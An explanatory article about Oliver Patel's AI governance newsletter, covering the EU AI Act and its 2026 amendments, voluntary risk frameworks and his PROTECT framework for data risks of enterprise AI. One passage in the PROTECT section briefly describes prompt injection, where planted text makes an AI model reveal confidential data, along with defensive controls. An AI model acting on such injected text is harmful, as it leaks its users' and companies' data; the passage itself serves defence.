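# Enterprise AI Governance: Oliver Patel's newsletter on AI compliance inside companies

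## The newsletter, its author and its readers

*Enterprise AI Governance* is a free email newsletter about AI governance inside companies, meaning the policies, processes and controls that determine how they build, buy and use artificial intelligence. Oliver Patel, who leads AI governance at the drug company AstraZeneca, started it on Substack in December 2024. He writes in a personal capacity, for people who have to turn AI laws and standards into rules their colleagues will follow. Much of the newsletter concerns the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, in force since August 2024. Patel also covers the data risks of generative AI and, increasingly, AI agents, which plan and carry out actions with software tools instead of only producing text or predictions.

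### Format and growth

Many issues consist of a list and a graphic, which Patel calls a cheat sheet. The third issue, from the last days of 2024, is typical. *10 AI Governance predictions for 2025* (Patel, 2024) makes ten forecasts and gives three tips for the year, then condenses the forecasts into a one-page graphic. The fourth issue, *Top 20 AI Governance Papers of 2024 (part 1)*, summarises a year's research and explains why it matters to practitioners. Later cheat sheets were more ambitious. *EU AI Act Amendments Cheat Sheet* (Patel, 2026) fits the negotiating positions of three EU institutions, which run to more than 180 pages of legal text, into one chart covering eight topics.

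Patel's other habit is using mnemonics. PROTECT, for instance, stands for seven kinds of data risk. *Frontier Challenges in Enterprise AI Governance* (Patel, 2026), a keynote he gave to information managers on 28 April 2026, uses "3 Gs" for democratised AI, his term for when all employees, not only technical teams, can use and build AI. The Gs are guidance on what staff are accountable for, a green light for particular tools and data sources, and guardrails inside the approved software. The mnemonic is easy to remember and use in a meeting, but readers still have to do the hard part of deciding which data sources get the green light. When the podcast The Road to Accountable AI introduced Patel, it credited his online following to his acronyms and visual frameworks.

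The subscriber list grew quickly. In the third issue, Patel thanked more than 850 people who had subscribed in the previous two weeks. By the keynote sixteen months later, Patel reported nearly 8,000 subscribers, and a speaker biography on the conference site of ISG, a technology research firm, gives a figure of more than 8,000. These numbers come from Patel's own issues and biographies, and they count sign-ups to a free list rather than people who read it.

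Reletter's newsletter directory entry, *Enterprise AI Governance*, describes the newsletter as weekly, but it has come out less often than that. Issue 3 appeared at the end of December 2024 and issue 44, the amendments cheat sheet, around the start of April 2026, an average of about one issue every eleven days. The pace then dropped. In June 2026 Reletter counted 46 issues, all free, so only two had followed the cheat sheet in almost three months. Patel had apologised to readers for a gap, explaining that he was finishing a book. In the newest issue, then 19 days old, he argued that banning AI is not an effective AI policy.

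### The author

Patel came to AI governance through data protection and public policy, and his choice of topics reflects that background. According to *Oliver Patel*, a profile by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), he spent several years as a researcher at University College London. He then became Head of Inbound Data Flows for the UK government, where he led work on the EU-UK data adequacy agreements. Under an adequacy decision, the EU accepts that another country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there without extra legal safeguards. Patel then became Director of Public Policy at Holistic AI, a company that sells AI risk management, before joining AstraZeneca.

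Someone with that background will notice that a chatbot subscription may involve sending personal data across a border, and will follow an EU legislative negotiation line by line. Patel has also used graphics in his teaching, speaking at a 2024 IAPP congress in a session billed as explaining the AI Act in ten simple graphics. He teaches IAPP's AI Governance Professional certificate. The OECD's *Oliver Patel* lists him as a business member of its Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability (the OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries).

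Patel's job title varies between sources. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Oliver Patel*, a listing for a June 2026 conference, describes him as Head of Enterprise AI Governance at AstraZeneca. IAPP's *Research Advisory Board*, an undated member list, lists him as Senior Director, Enterprise AI Governance and Enablement, at the same company.

Patel announced his book, *Fundamentals of AI Governance*, for September 2026, but its publication is unconfirmed, and his biography at ISG still calls it forthcoming. He also advertises it in the newsletter's free issues. In the amendments issue, he invited readers to sign up to pre-order it at a 25% discount and promised that it would contain more than 150 original cheat sheets. The free graphics therefore also serve as samples of the book. That doesn't make them wrong, but it gives him a commercial reason to present governance as simple enough to summarize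 on one page.

Patel marked the keynote as his personal views, so his advice in it does not represent AstraZeneca's policy, even though his biography there leads with the company. In the amendments issue, he stated that nothing in it is legal advice and told readers to consult a qualified lawyer. That disclaimer is worth taking literally because a one-page chart of a law has to leave out exceptions, and a company's case may depend on one of them.

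### Who reads it, and what they have to produce

Patel addresses "AI governance professionals", but that job title is new, and many people who do the work have other titles in compliance, legal, privacy or risk departments. Job titles on IAPP's advisory board suggest that some companies add the work to older posts. IAPP lists a Global Chief Privacy and AI Governance Officer at the concert company Live Nation and a Head of AI and Data Governance at the software firm GlobalLogic.

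These people mostly produce documents and make decisions for their employers. WORK180's *Senior Director, AI Governance*, an advert for a job in drug research, lists duties that include overseeing AI governance assessments, developing policies for responsible use and keeping track of changing regulation. Patel divides the work into ten pillars. Some are things a team can hand over: written policies, an inventory of the AI systems in use, risk assessments, checks on suppliers and staff training. Others are closer to running a department, such as setting up who oversees what, auditing the results, building technical limits into software and linking AI reviews with the company's other digital reviews.

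The comments show demand for ready-made material. Under the third issue, one reader asked for a collection of toolkits and templates after struggling to create one for clients. In early 2026, Patel published an issue on twelve templates and toolkits for AI risk assessments.

In the keynote, Patel argued that governance should be proportionate, that it does not mean governing every use of AI, and that the risks of not using AI can exceed the risks of using it. This argument will help a compliance officer who wants management's support, but the newsletter will be less useful to someone looking for reasons to refuse a project.

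### Ethics, responsible AI and governance

People in the field use the terms AI ethics, responsible AI and AI governance loosely, but Patel treats them as separate layers. AI ethics is about working out the right thing to do. Responsible AI is a set of principles, such as fairness and transparency, that an organisation adopts in response. AI governance is the operational layer, which puts those principles and risk management into practice through policies, processes and checks on particular systems.

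In hiring, whether software should ever reject a job applicant is an ethical question. "We treat applicants fairly" is a principle of responsible AI. A rule that a recruiter must read every application the software ranks in the bottom half, with a log to prove it, is governance. The IEEE Standards Association's *AI Ethics vs. AI Governance* draws a similar distinction with two terms instead of three. Usage outside the newsletter is less consistent, and many companies call the whole programme "responsible AI", including its rules and committees. The distinction is most useful for checking what a company lacks. If it has published principles but cannot name the person who enforces them, it does not yet have governance.

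### How the AI Act sorts AI

The Act attaches duties to uses of AI according to their risk. Patel presents it in five categories:

- **Prohibited practices**, such as social scoring or inferring employees' emotions at work.
- **High-risk AI systems**, which the Act allows only under strict duties. A system lands here because of its use (Annex III of the Act names hiring, credit scoring and others) or because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device (Annex I).
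- **Systems that require transparency**. A chatbot has to make clear that it is a machine, for example.
- **General-purpose AI models**, the large models on which other companies build products.
- **General-purpose AI models with systemic risk**, the most capable of these, whose developers carry additional duties.

The list confuses newcomers because the first three categories concern practices and finished systems, while the last two concern the models underneath. One product can therefore involve several categories at once. A recruitment chatbot, for example, may be a high-risk system with transparency duties that runs on another firm's general-purpose model. The list also omits the most ordinary systems, such as spam filters, and the Act imposes very few obligations on companies that use them.

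A company's duties also depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. Providers have the heaviest duties, but most companies are deployers of most of the AI they use.

The AI Omnibus, the amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, kept this architecture. Fazlioglu (2026), in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, found that the political agreement behind the regulation preserved the overall structure and the risk-based approach. The boundaries of the high-risk category are less settled. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Commission issued new draft guidelines on classification at about the time the EU completed the amendment.

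### Two voluntary frameworks

The AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST (NIST AI RMF, 2023) is free and voluntary. It divides AI risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers the policies, responsibilities and appetite for risk that the other functions rely on. *Map* means describing a system's purpose and setting, and who it could harm. *Measure* means testing and tracking those risks. *Manage* means ranking the risks and acting on them, which can include not using the system. The order is flexible, so a team may return to its description of the system after a bad test result. The goal is trustworthy AI, which NIST breaks down into seven characteristics, including safety, privacy and fairness with harmful bias under control.

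ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, requires an organisation to have a management system for AI, similar to those long used in quality and information security standards. Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The organisation plans for risks, provides trained people and resources, controls its operations, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. An outside auditor can certify the system, and a supplier can show the certificate to customers.

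### One hiring tool, three sets of demands

Suppose a company in the EU buys a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants for its recruiters. Under the EU AI Act, the vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer. Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so the tool is presumed to be high-risk. The Act makes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. But the exception never covers systems that profile people, which this tool does by scoring applicants on their working lives.

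Before selling the tool, the vendor must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation and instructions, design the tool so that humans can oversee it, and carry out a conformity assessment. The buyer has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, check that any input data it controls is relevant, monitor the tool, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that the tool helps make decisions about them, and a rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation of the tool's part in the decision. Under the AI Omnibus, these duties start on 2 December 2027. From then, breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

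Suppose that after some months the tool is putting forward 30 of every 100 men who apply and 20 of every 100 women with similar qualifications. The AI Act sets no figure at which such a gap becomes unlawful; discrimination law deals with that separately. But if the company that bought the tool has reason to think it endangers applicants' fundamental rights, the Act says the company must inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend use.

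A team that follows the NIST AI RMF should have been looking for the gap from the start. When mapping the tool, it would have recorded that the tool might disadvantage women. To measure the gap, it would have picked a metric and run the tool on past applications before any recruiter relied on it. The team would then have to decide whether to demand a fix, restrict the tool or drop it, and its governance rules should specify who decides. NIST sets no pass mark either, and no regulator checks whether the team did any of this.

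An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would examine the same gap less directly. The auditor would ask whether the company had assessed the CV ranker's effects on applicants, who was responsible for monitoring the results, and whether the company had corrected the problem and recorded the correction. The auditor examines whether the company can find and fix such problems across all its AI, and does not certify the tool. A certified company can therefore still have a biased CV ranker, and its certificate would not fulfil its duties under the Act.

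A company's role can also change unexpectedly. If a recruiter sets up the firm's general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs, the company has changed the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one, and under Article 25 of the Act it can become the provider, with the vendor's long list of duties. A check that starts in the purchasing department would miss this because nobody bought anything. Democratised AI makes this mistake much easier to make.

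## Following the EU AI Act as it was amended

A company can catch the recruiter's mistake only if it knows what its staff do with AI. An inventory of AI systems, one of Patel's ten pillars, provides that information if it records uses as well as products. For example, the entry "chatbot, ranks job applicants" points to a high-risk use under Annex III and a possible change in the company's role, which the entry "chatbot, general office use" would not reveal. The classification also determines which deadline applies, and the EU moved those deadlines in 2026.

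### AI literacy and Article 4

An inventory won't help if the recruiter never reports the new use. Staff training, another of Patel's pillars, is meant to prevent that. Article 4 of the Act makes some version of it compulsory for every provider and deployer, whatever the risk category of their systems. The duty began on 2 February 2025, but national authorities were to start enforcing it only in August 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*.

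Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy* reproduces the original wording, which required companies to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and anyone else operating AI on their behalf, such as contractors. There is no set syllabus, but a company has to consider what people already know, where they will use the system and whom they will use it on. A recruiter who uses a CV ranker doesn't need to know how engineers train a neural network, but does need to know when to overrule the scores and that they may disadvantage women. The engineer who connects the ranker to the applicant database probably understands the software but may know nothing about discrimination, so the two need different training.

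*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, recommends that companies keep good records of what they have done, so that they can prove compliance. It does not ask for standardised courses, outside certificates or an AI officer. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed.

### Why the EU reopened the law

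Before issue 44, Patel had written about the reasons for the amendment, the Commission's proposal and the Council's response. His account of the reasons gave weight to the Draghi report, a 2024 study of European competitiveness commissioned by the EU and written by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank. Draghi found that Europe had failed to build an innovative technology economy, and Lawfare describes the Commission's later proposals as a dramatic change of course that followed his prompt. *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act* (Nugent, 2025) reported that he had also criticised the Act directly, calling it a "source of uncertainty", and had joined those who wanted a pause.

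Another reason was that the harmonised standards the Act relies on were late. These are technical documents that turn a duty such as "be accurate" into something a vendor can test. A vendor that follows the standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding duty. Without one, it has to work out for itself what is good enough and hope that the authorities agree. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) traced the calls for a pause to the difficulty of turning the Act into technical guidance and standards, and to its overlap with other laws. The recitals (the official reasons) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, add that many national authorities and assessment bodies were not ready.

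These reasons support different remedies. Starting the duties later is the obvious fix if the standards are late, but it achieves little if the Act makes European companies less competitive. In that case, the duties themselves should be lighter. The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 combined some delay with some lightening of the duties.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 13 March 2026. Parliament followed on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, and negotiations could begin. Issue 44 came out the following week, with a cheat sheet that also showed the existing law. Patel picked out five findings in the accompanying text, all of which can now be compared with the adopted law.

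### High-risk dates

Patel reported that the EU institutions were converging on delaying the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The adopted regulation set that later date. It also delayed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The word "converging" hid a disagreement over how to set the start date. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the Commission wanted the duties to begin when standards or other guidance were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest for Annex III. Under that version, a compliance officer could not have put a start date in a project plan. The Council and Parliament both preferred fixed dates, as Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) noted, and that approach was adopted.

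The amendments delayed only some of the AI Act's duties. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the existing prohibitions and the duties for general-purpose models continued to apply, and most transparency duties still began on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video had to mark the output as artificial from that date, but those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026.

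### Sensitive data and registration

Patel found that the Council and Parliament had cut back the Commission's more ambitious simplifications on two subjects. The first was sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, health or religion. A company may need this data to check whether its AI treats some groups worse, but data protection law restricts its use. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, and the Commission proposed a wider one.

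The adopted Article 4a extends the exception to deployers, and to providers of other AI systems and models, but only where using the data is "strictly necessary". The company must show that anonymised or synthetic data would not work. It must also restrict access, keep records of its reasons and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. An employer that wants to know whether its CV ranker marks down applicants from an ethnic minority can now use the exception itself, which previously only the vendor could do. The arrangement will be awkward in practice because no other party may receive or access the data, so the employer can tell the vendor about any bias it finds but cannot send the records that show it.

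Under the original Act, a provider that considered an Annex III system exempt because it posed no significant risk had to document that judgement and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement. Most governments wanted to restore it in a simpler form, and only France clearly supported abolishing it, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI*.

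The EU kept the registration requirement but removed two items from the form: a summary of the provider's reasons for claiming the exemption, and a list of the countries where the system is on sale. The provider still has to write its assessment, and the authorities can ask for it. But a journalist or trade union looking at the database will see only which exemption the provider claims, not why. Omitting a paragraph and a list of countries saves the provider little work, which doesn't seem to justify the lost scrutiny.

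### Literacy

Patel was more tentative about AI literacy, writing that Parliament was "ostensibly" keener than the Council and Commission to keep a broad, explicit duty. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* reported that the Commission had wanted to make itself and member states responsible for literacy. Governments were split, with Austria, Poland and Bulgaria among those willing to move at least part of the duty away from companies.

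The final text keeps the duty on companies, largely as Parliament wanted, but weakens it. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

This probably changes little for a company that already trains its staff. During the negotiations, Roccia observed in *A view from Brussels* that many organisations were still investing in AI literacy despite the proposed softening, because their own governance depended on it. The change matters more for a company that had done nothing. It still has to do something, but an authority will find it harder to argue that a short course was insufficient.

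### The new prohibition

Patel also found that the Council and Parliament had broadly agreed to ban a new practice. This became the ban on "nudification" apps, which make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Matheson's *EU AI Digital Omnibus Proposal* noted at the time that only the Council's text expressly covered child sexual abuse material. The final law bans both, and the bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

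A provider breaks the law if its system is intended for such images, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical modification and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make them. A marketing department using an ordinary image generator therefore faces little legal risk from an accidental output, but a company that offers an image tool under its own name has to check its filters.

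### What nearly stopped the deal

None of the five findings concerned the dispute that almost ended the negotiations. Talks collapsed in late April because the German government was divided over industrial AI, according to Vulcan Consulting's *Agreement on AI rules changes*. Germany had been pushing to exempt applications such as machinery, which already had their own safety rules. Governments backed the German position on 6 May, and the negotiators reached a deal early the next morning.

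As expected, the amendment moved machinery out of the main part of the high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. An industrial robot manufacturer that relied on the five findings to plan its compliance would have missed the change that affected it most.

Parliament adopted its final position on 16 June, and the Council made its decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The April cheat sheet's account of the rules in force is therefore out of date.

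### Prepare or wait?

In a comment on issue 44, a reader objected that convergence was not law. With the August deadline four months away, companies had to either meet it or bet on an extension that did not yet exist. The reader called this a question of risk tolerance rather than compliance. Patel had written that the delay "will" give companies 16 more months, which was a reasonable forecast but not a sound basis for a compliance plan.

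The dilemma was hardest where a high-risk system was due to launch after 2 August 2026 or the vendor kept redesigning it. The original Act already exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before that date, unless their design changed significantly afterwards, so a company with a finished, stable tool could wait with little worry.

In an example with invented figures, a vendor plans to launch a CV ranker in September 2026. Preparing by August costs €300,000, and the vendor will have to redo €100,000 of that work once the standards appear. If it waits and the extension fails, the delayed launch and rushed compliance work cost it €1 million.

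| | Extension arrives in time | Extension fails or comes late |
|---|---|---|
| **Prepare** | €100,000 of work to redo, and the rest of the money spent up to 16 months early | €100,000 of work to redo, but the launch goes ahead |
| **Wait** | No extra cost | €1 million lost, or an unlawful launch with a possible fine |

Waiting costs less on average only if the chance of failure is below 10%, since a tenth of €1 million equals the €100,000 of wasted work. In early April, when the three institutions agreed on the date and Parliament had voted for it by a wide margin, a vendor could have defended an estimate below 10%. That would have been much harder after the talks collapsed at the end of the month. The institutions still agreed on the date, but it was held up by their dispute over machinery, which was part of the same bill.

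The result depends heavily on the costs. An employer that only uses a CV ranker can switch it off and have recruiters read the applications, so being caught unprepared costs it far less than it costs the vendor. The threat of a fine was also weaker than the legal maximum implied, because many national authorities were not ready to enforce the rules. MLex reported that some governments had suggested retroactive fixes. But even without enforcement, a vendor's corporate customers might have refused to buy an unlawful product.

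The experts MLex cited thought companies might be better off preparing anyway, since early movers gain an advantage. That seems right for most of the work. Whether or not the extension passed, a company would have needed the inventory, the classification, a named person to oversee each system and tests for bias. It made sense to postpone only the work that depended on unfinished standards, such as the final technical file for a conformity assessment. A vendor that split the work this way would have had less to redo if the extension passed and less left to finish in a hurry if it failed.

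The companies that waited saved money, but that doesn't show that waiting was the right decision given the risk they faced at the time.

### Patel's view of the Act

Patel considers the Act "uniquely comprehensive and stringent". It covers every sector and reaches companies outside the EU, so he considers understanding and following it integral to the job. He also calls it "fiendishly complex" and sympathises with practitioners who must now track amendments to a law that does not yet fully apply. In 2024, he predicted that no other country would copy it in full.

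Patel thinks the early amendment shows how hard it is to regulate AI as early as the EU did, which the UK government had warned about, and also reflects growing pressure within the EU to ease the burden on businesses. The recitals give his first explanation some support, because the EU set dates for duties before anyone had written the standards needed to meet them. But that was partly a scheduling mistake, which a slower timetable could have avoided without abandoning the law. Business pressure can also lead to amendments to a workable law, so reopening the Act is weaker evidence against regulating early than it first appears. Nor is the nudification ban evidence against regulating early, since it adds a rule in response to a technology that had spread since 2024, and any AI law will need changes like that whenever it is passed.

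### Weaker protection or the same burden later?

Some critics think simplification goes too far. The EU AI Act Newsletter, a separate publication, reported Amnesty International's argument that the Commission's proposals would roll back people's rights to feed AI. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk*, written before the proposals, disputed the common argument that the Act can be cut because other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, already cover the same issues. It argued that these laws are often poorly suited to AI-specific problems, and that the Act already explains how to handle overlaps.

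The final text addresses some of this by keeping registration and the strict test for using sensitive data. It also partly accepts the overlap argument by letting the Commission limit particular high-risk duties for AI in regulated products where it finds that product law gives equivalent protection. The exemption for existing systems now runs to the new deadlines, so a vendor can launch a CV ranker in November 2027 and keep selling the same model without the high-risk duties as long as it makes no significant change to the design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Vendors usually change their software before long, which limits the effect of this exemption. Still, the amendment could remove the duties for some systems for years, so calling it a 16-month delay understates its effect.

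Vera Lúcia Raposo makes nearly the opposite complaint in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She welcomes the nudification ban but considers most of the other changes cosmetic. The standards are still unfinished and have to work for sectors as different as healthcare and policing. Few assessment bodies are qualified to check a product under several laws at once. A vendor that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still not have it when the new deadline arrives. She also does not accept that this uncertainty protects anyone's rights, because it favours companies with enough lawyers and money to cope.

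"Cosmetic" is too strong a word for these changes. The regulation narrows the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, and whose failure would endanger nobody, no longer risks being classified as high-risk. It also lightens the burden on companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business by letting them use simplified technical documentation.

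Raposo's point about the standards is better supported. The recitals call on the Commission to have guidance and other support in place in good time, but the Annex III duties start on 2 December 2027 even if that support is late or the standards are unfinished. A vendor still waiting for the standards then would need the EU to amend the Act again for more time.

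## Controlling data risks: the PROTECT framework

Employees already put confidential data into AI tools, and the extra time that the AI Omnibus gave companies does not help with this more ordinary problem. *The PROTECT Framework* (Patel, 2025) describes seven ways a company can lose or misuse data through AI and proposes controls for each. The article, issue 31 of the newsletter, grew out of Patel's series *Top 10 Challenges for AI Governance Leaders in 2025*.

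### More projects than a team can review

The series starts from the problem that once every employee can use AI, a company produces AI projects faster than its governance team can assess them. Patel concluded that the team has to narrow its work to the most serious risks, or the many minor projects will distract it from them.

Patel calls the cause democratised AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the phrase: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, a wider share of the profits and a wider say in how society governs it. Patel means only the first two, which he split into six degrees in his keynote. At the lowest, only technical teams have access. Staff then get a basic chatbot, several tools, assistants they can customise, and platforms for building and sharing their own apps. At the highest, they deploy AI agents. The degree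 affects how much a reviewer has to check. Someone with a chatbot can leak what they paste into it, while someone who builds an app on company data and shares it can expose that data to the whole organisation.

The team has to choose which projects get a full review. Suppose it has 100 hours a week for reviews, a full review takes ten hours, and staff propose 60 projects a week. Reviewing them all would take 600 hours. If the team instead screens each project for half an hour, it uses 30 hours and has time for seven full reviews. That works if about seven of the 60 are serious. If 12 are, the company needs more reviewers or fewer projects, but it will be tempted to raise the threshold for a full review until only seven qualify.

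Data leaders described this kind of screening in DataIQ's *Navigating AI Risk*. Criteria included whether a project uses personal data, affects customers, depends on third parties or makes automated decisions. Some organisations also save time by using one assessment for several comparable projects, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (2025) found that it is unclear which projects count as comparable.

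Screening only works on projects that someone submits. *Key Takeaways From the AI Governance Roundtable at Loeb's AI Summit*, by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, summarises a discussion among companies in early 2026. Several participants said that some tools and uses were not reviewed. An employee who opens a free chatbot submits nothing for review, and PROTECT addresses this kind of use first.

### The seven risks

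Suppose a purchasing manager at a company in the EU joins a video call to negotiate with a supplier. She adds a free AI note-taker that her employer has not approved. It records the supplier's prices, which a confidentiality agreement covers. After the supplier hangs up, she and a colleague stay on the call to discuss the most they would pay. The tool then emails the whole transcript to everyone on the invitation, including the supplier.

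The P in PROTECT stands for public AI tool usage. Patel calls this arguably the most severe of the risks, because it is easy to do and difficult to prevent. There are thousands of such tools, and even a company that pays for a leading chatbot may get new features later than consumers do. He argues that a company loses control of its data once it has gone into a public tool. The tool's maker might train a model on the data, and the model might later reveal it to a competitor. The data might also end up on the open internet, as happened when search engines indexed chats that users had shared. A court might also order the maker to keep the data.

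These outcomes are not equally likely. A competitor could learn the manager's top price from a model only if the maker trained it on her transcript, the model memorised the price, and the competitor asked the right question. Patel gives real examples of the other two outcomes but none of this one. A company explaining the risk to staff would do better to start with the indexed chats.

Patel's control here is the 3 Gs: guidance, green light and guardrails. The guidance covers why public tools are risky. The green light means approving good tools that can process confidential data. The guardrails include filters that stop certain kinds of data from going in or coming out.

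The manager's note-taker falls under this theme. Guidance might have stopped her, and an approved note-taker would have removed her reason for bringing her own. But the guardrails would not have helped, because a filter inside the company's approved tools doesn't check data entered into an unapproved one. The company could also have set its meeting software to refuse unknown bots, a control missing from issue 31.

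Rogue internal AI projects are systems that a team builds or buys without going through the mandatory reviews. The manager's free account is hardly a project, but this theme would apply if her department bought 50 licences and connected the note-taker to its contract archive without telling anyone. Patel thinks such teams are usually enthusiastic, under pressure or unaware of the rules, and seldom malicious. He therefore wants a review process that is easy to get through, with more scrutiny for more sensitive data. Softwire's *Proportionate by design* gives a first-hand account of a government department during the pandemic where official approval was so slow that staff installed and commissioned their own software. That is one person's recollection on a consultancy's website, but participants in the law firm's discussion also complained that long reviews put people off.

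The O is for opportunistic vendors, which train their AI on a customer's data, possibly without the customer knowing. Patel considers this much less dangerous if only that customer can use the resulting model. If other customers can use it too, they may benefit from what it learned. He advises companies to consider a contract that forbids such training on their prompts, inputs, outputs and logs, and to investigate vendors before buying. The theme applies to the note-taker if its terms allow training on recordings. The contract control would not have helped, though, because the manager accepted the terms with a click and the company's lawyers had nothing to negotiate. Investigating vendors is also difficult. Altiorem's *AI governance behind the scenes*, a summary of the Future of Privacy Forum's research, describes how trade secrets and opaque models keep companies from getting the information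 they need.

Under the first T, technical attacks and vulnerabilities, Patel focuses mainly on prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds an AI model text that makes it do something it should not, such as reveal confidential data. He recommends several overlapping defences, including checks on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and deliberate attempts to break high-risk systems before attackers do. Since none of these is foolproof, he also advises limiting who can use a sensitive system, what data it can reach and what it can do. This is sound advice because it reduces the damage when the other defences fail. The note-taker loss did not involve an attack, but the recording did create another copy for a thief to steal, on servers that the company's own defences do not cover.

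The E in PROTECT stands for embedded assistants and agents, which covers AI inside ordinary workplace software. Such an assistant can search everything its user has permission to open, which is often more than anyone intended. A salary spreadsheet accidentally shared with the whole company might go unnoticed for years, until an employee asks the assistant about pay. The assistant makes the permissions mistake far more likely to matter. Patel recommends fixing the permissions and giving agents only the data they need for their tasks.

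He also puts meeting bots in this group, and warns about people receiving transcripts of parts of a meeting they did not attend. The supplier learned the manager's top price this way. It was probably the most expensive loss in the example, and it had nothing to do with training or hackers. A setting that sent the transcript only to the manager would have prevented it.

Compliance, copyright and contractual breaches occur when a company uses data it holds in a way it has no right to. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, requires a lawful basis for processing personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest. Copyright may restrict what staff can upload, and agreements with other companies may restrict how they use those companies' information. The AI Act also has rules about training data. Patel wants legal reviews before a company obtains data, before it trains a model and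 before it puts a system into use. The note-taker raises at least two of these issues, because it sent the supplier's confidential prices to an outside company and processed the names and voices of everyone on the call. The manager didn't ask for a legal review, which would probably have caught both.

The last T stands for transfer violations. Cloud services often send data abroad, and the GDPR restricts this for personal data. A US vendor can receive such data freely if it has certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Otherwise the company needs another safeguard, usually standard contractual clauses. Patel advises checking this before signing up a vendor and mapping where the data goes next, including to the vendor's subcontractors. He also points to a 2025 US rule that restricts transfers of sensitive American data to countries such as China and Russia. Nobody at the company checked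 where the note-taker's maker processes recordings or under what safeguards, so they don't know whether using it broke transfer law.

So one click involved four of the seven themes, and possibly a fifth. An approved note-taker would have been the best single control, because the company would have settled the vendor's terms and the transfer arrangements before the meeting. But an approved tool can still email a transcript to the wrong people, and the supplier's agreement might forbid any recording. The company would still have needed a safe default for sharing transcripts and a manager who knew to ask the supplier first.

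### From a list of risks to a working control

PROTECT supplies content for several of Patel's ten pillars. For example, the vendor and transfer themes belong under procurement, and the rogue projects theme supports his pillar on streamlining a company's digital reviews. PROTECT also gives companies seven things to ask about in a risk assessment, but the assessment form has to come from elsewhere, such as his 2026 issue on templates and toolkits. According to Reletter, that issue introduced risk assessments as among the most "challenging, and contentious activities" in the field.

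The NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 set out a process for finding and treating the risks of any AI system. PROTECT adds a concrete list of data risks, in language a purchasing manager would understand. The list is useful because a team that starts without one will miss some risks. The Future of Privacy Forum found that many organisations struggle to anticipate all the risks of AI, partly because there are so many.

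The framework is much less helpful for deciding what to do first. Patel ranks public tools at the top but offers no method for scoring the other themes, and his ranking will not suit every company. Suppose a company expects 200 small leaks a year through public tools, each costing €500 to clean up, for a total of €100,000. It also sees a one-in-twenty chance each year that badly set file permissions will cause a €4 million loss, which averages €200,000 a year. It should probably fix the permissions first, even though it notices the leaks every week. These figures are invented, and a real company would have to guess at its own, but even rough guesses would show how the ranking depends on the frequency and cost of each kind of loss.

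PROTECT also sets no thresholds for oversight. Patel says oversight should increase with the sensitivity of the data, but each company has to decide whether, say, a supplier's price list requires a full review or a quick check. CSIRO's *RAI Risk Assessment*, guidance from Australia's national science agency, warns that risk ratings can be subjective and recommends concrete measurements to counter this. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* covers monitoring and reporting as well as identifying and treating risks, whereas PROTECT mostly stops at treatment.

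A control can exist on paper and fail in practice. A company could test its upload filter by sending it 100 documents containing fake customer records. If 12 get through, the company knows roughly how far to trust the filter with that type of document, and it can repeat the test after the next software update. It could also test its meeting software by inviting an unapproved bot to a call. Both tests are quick, and management would learn more from them than from a completed checklist.

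### Bans and approved tools

In *Banning AI is not an effective AI policy*, published in May 2026, Patel criticised organisations that respond to AI with severe or disproportionate restrictions, including outright bans, according to Reletter. Yet in PROTECT, he says that employees should avoid public tools if the company wants control over its data. A manager who hears both messages could reasonably ask whether he supports bans.

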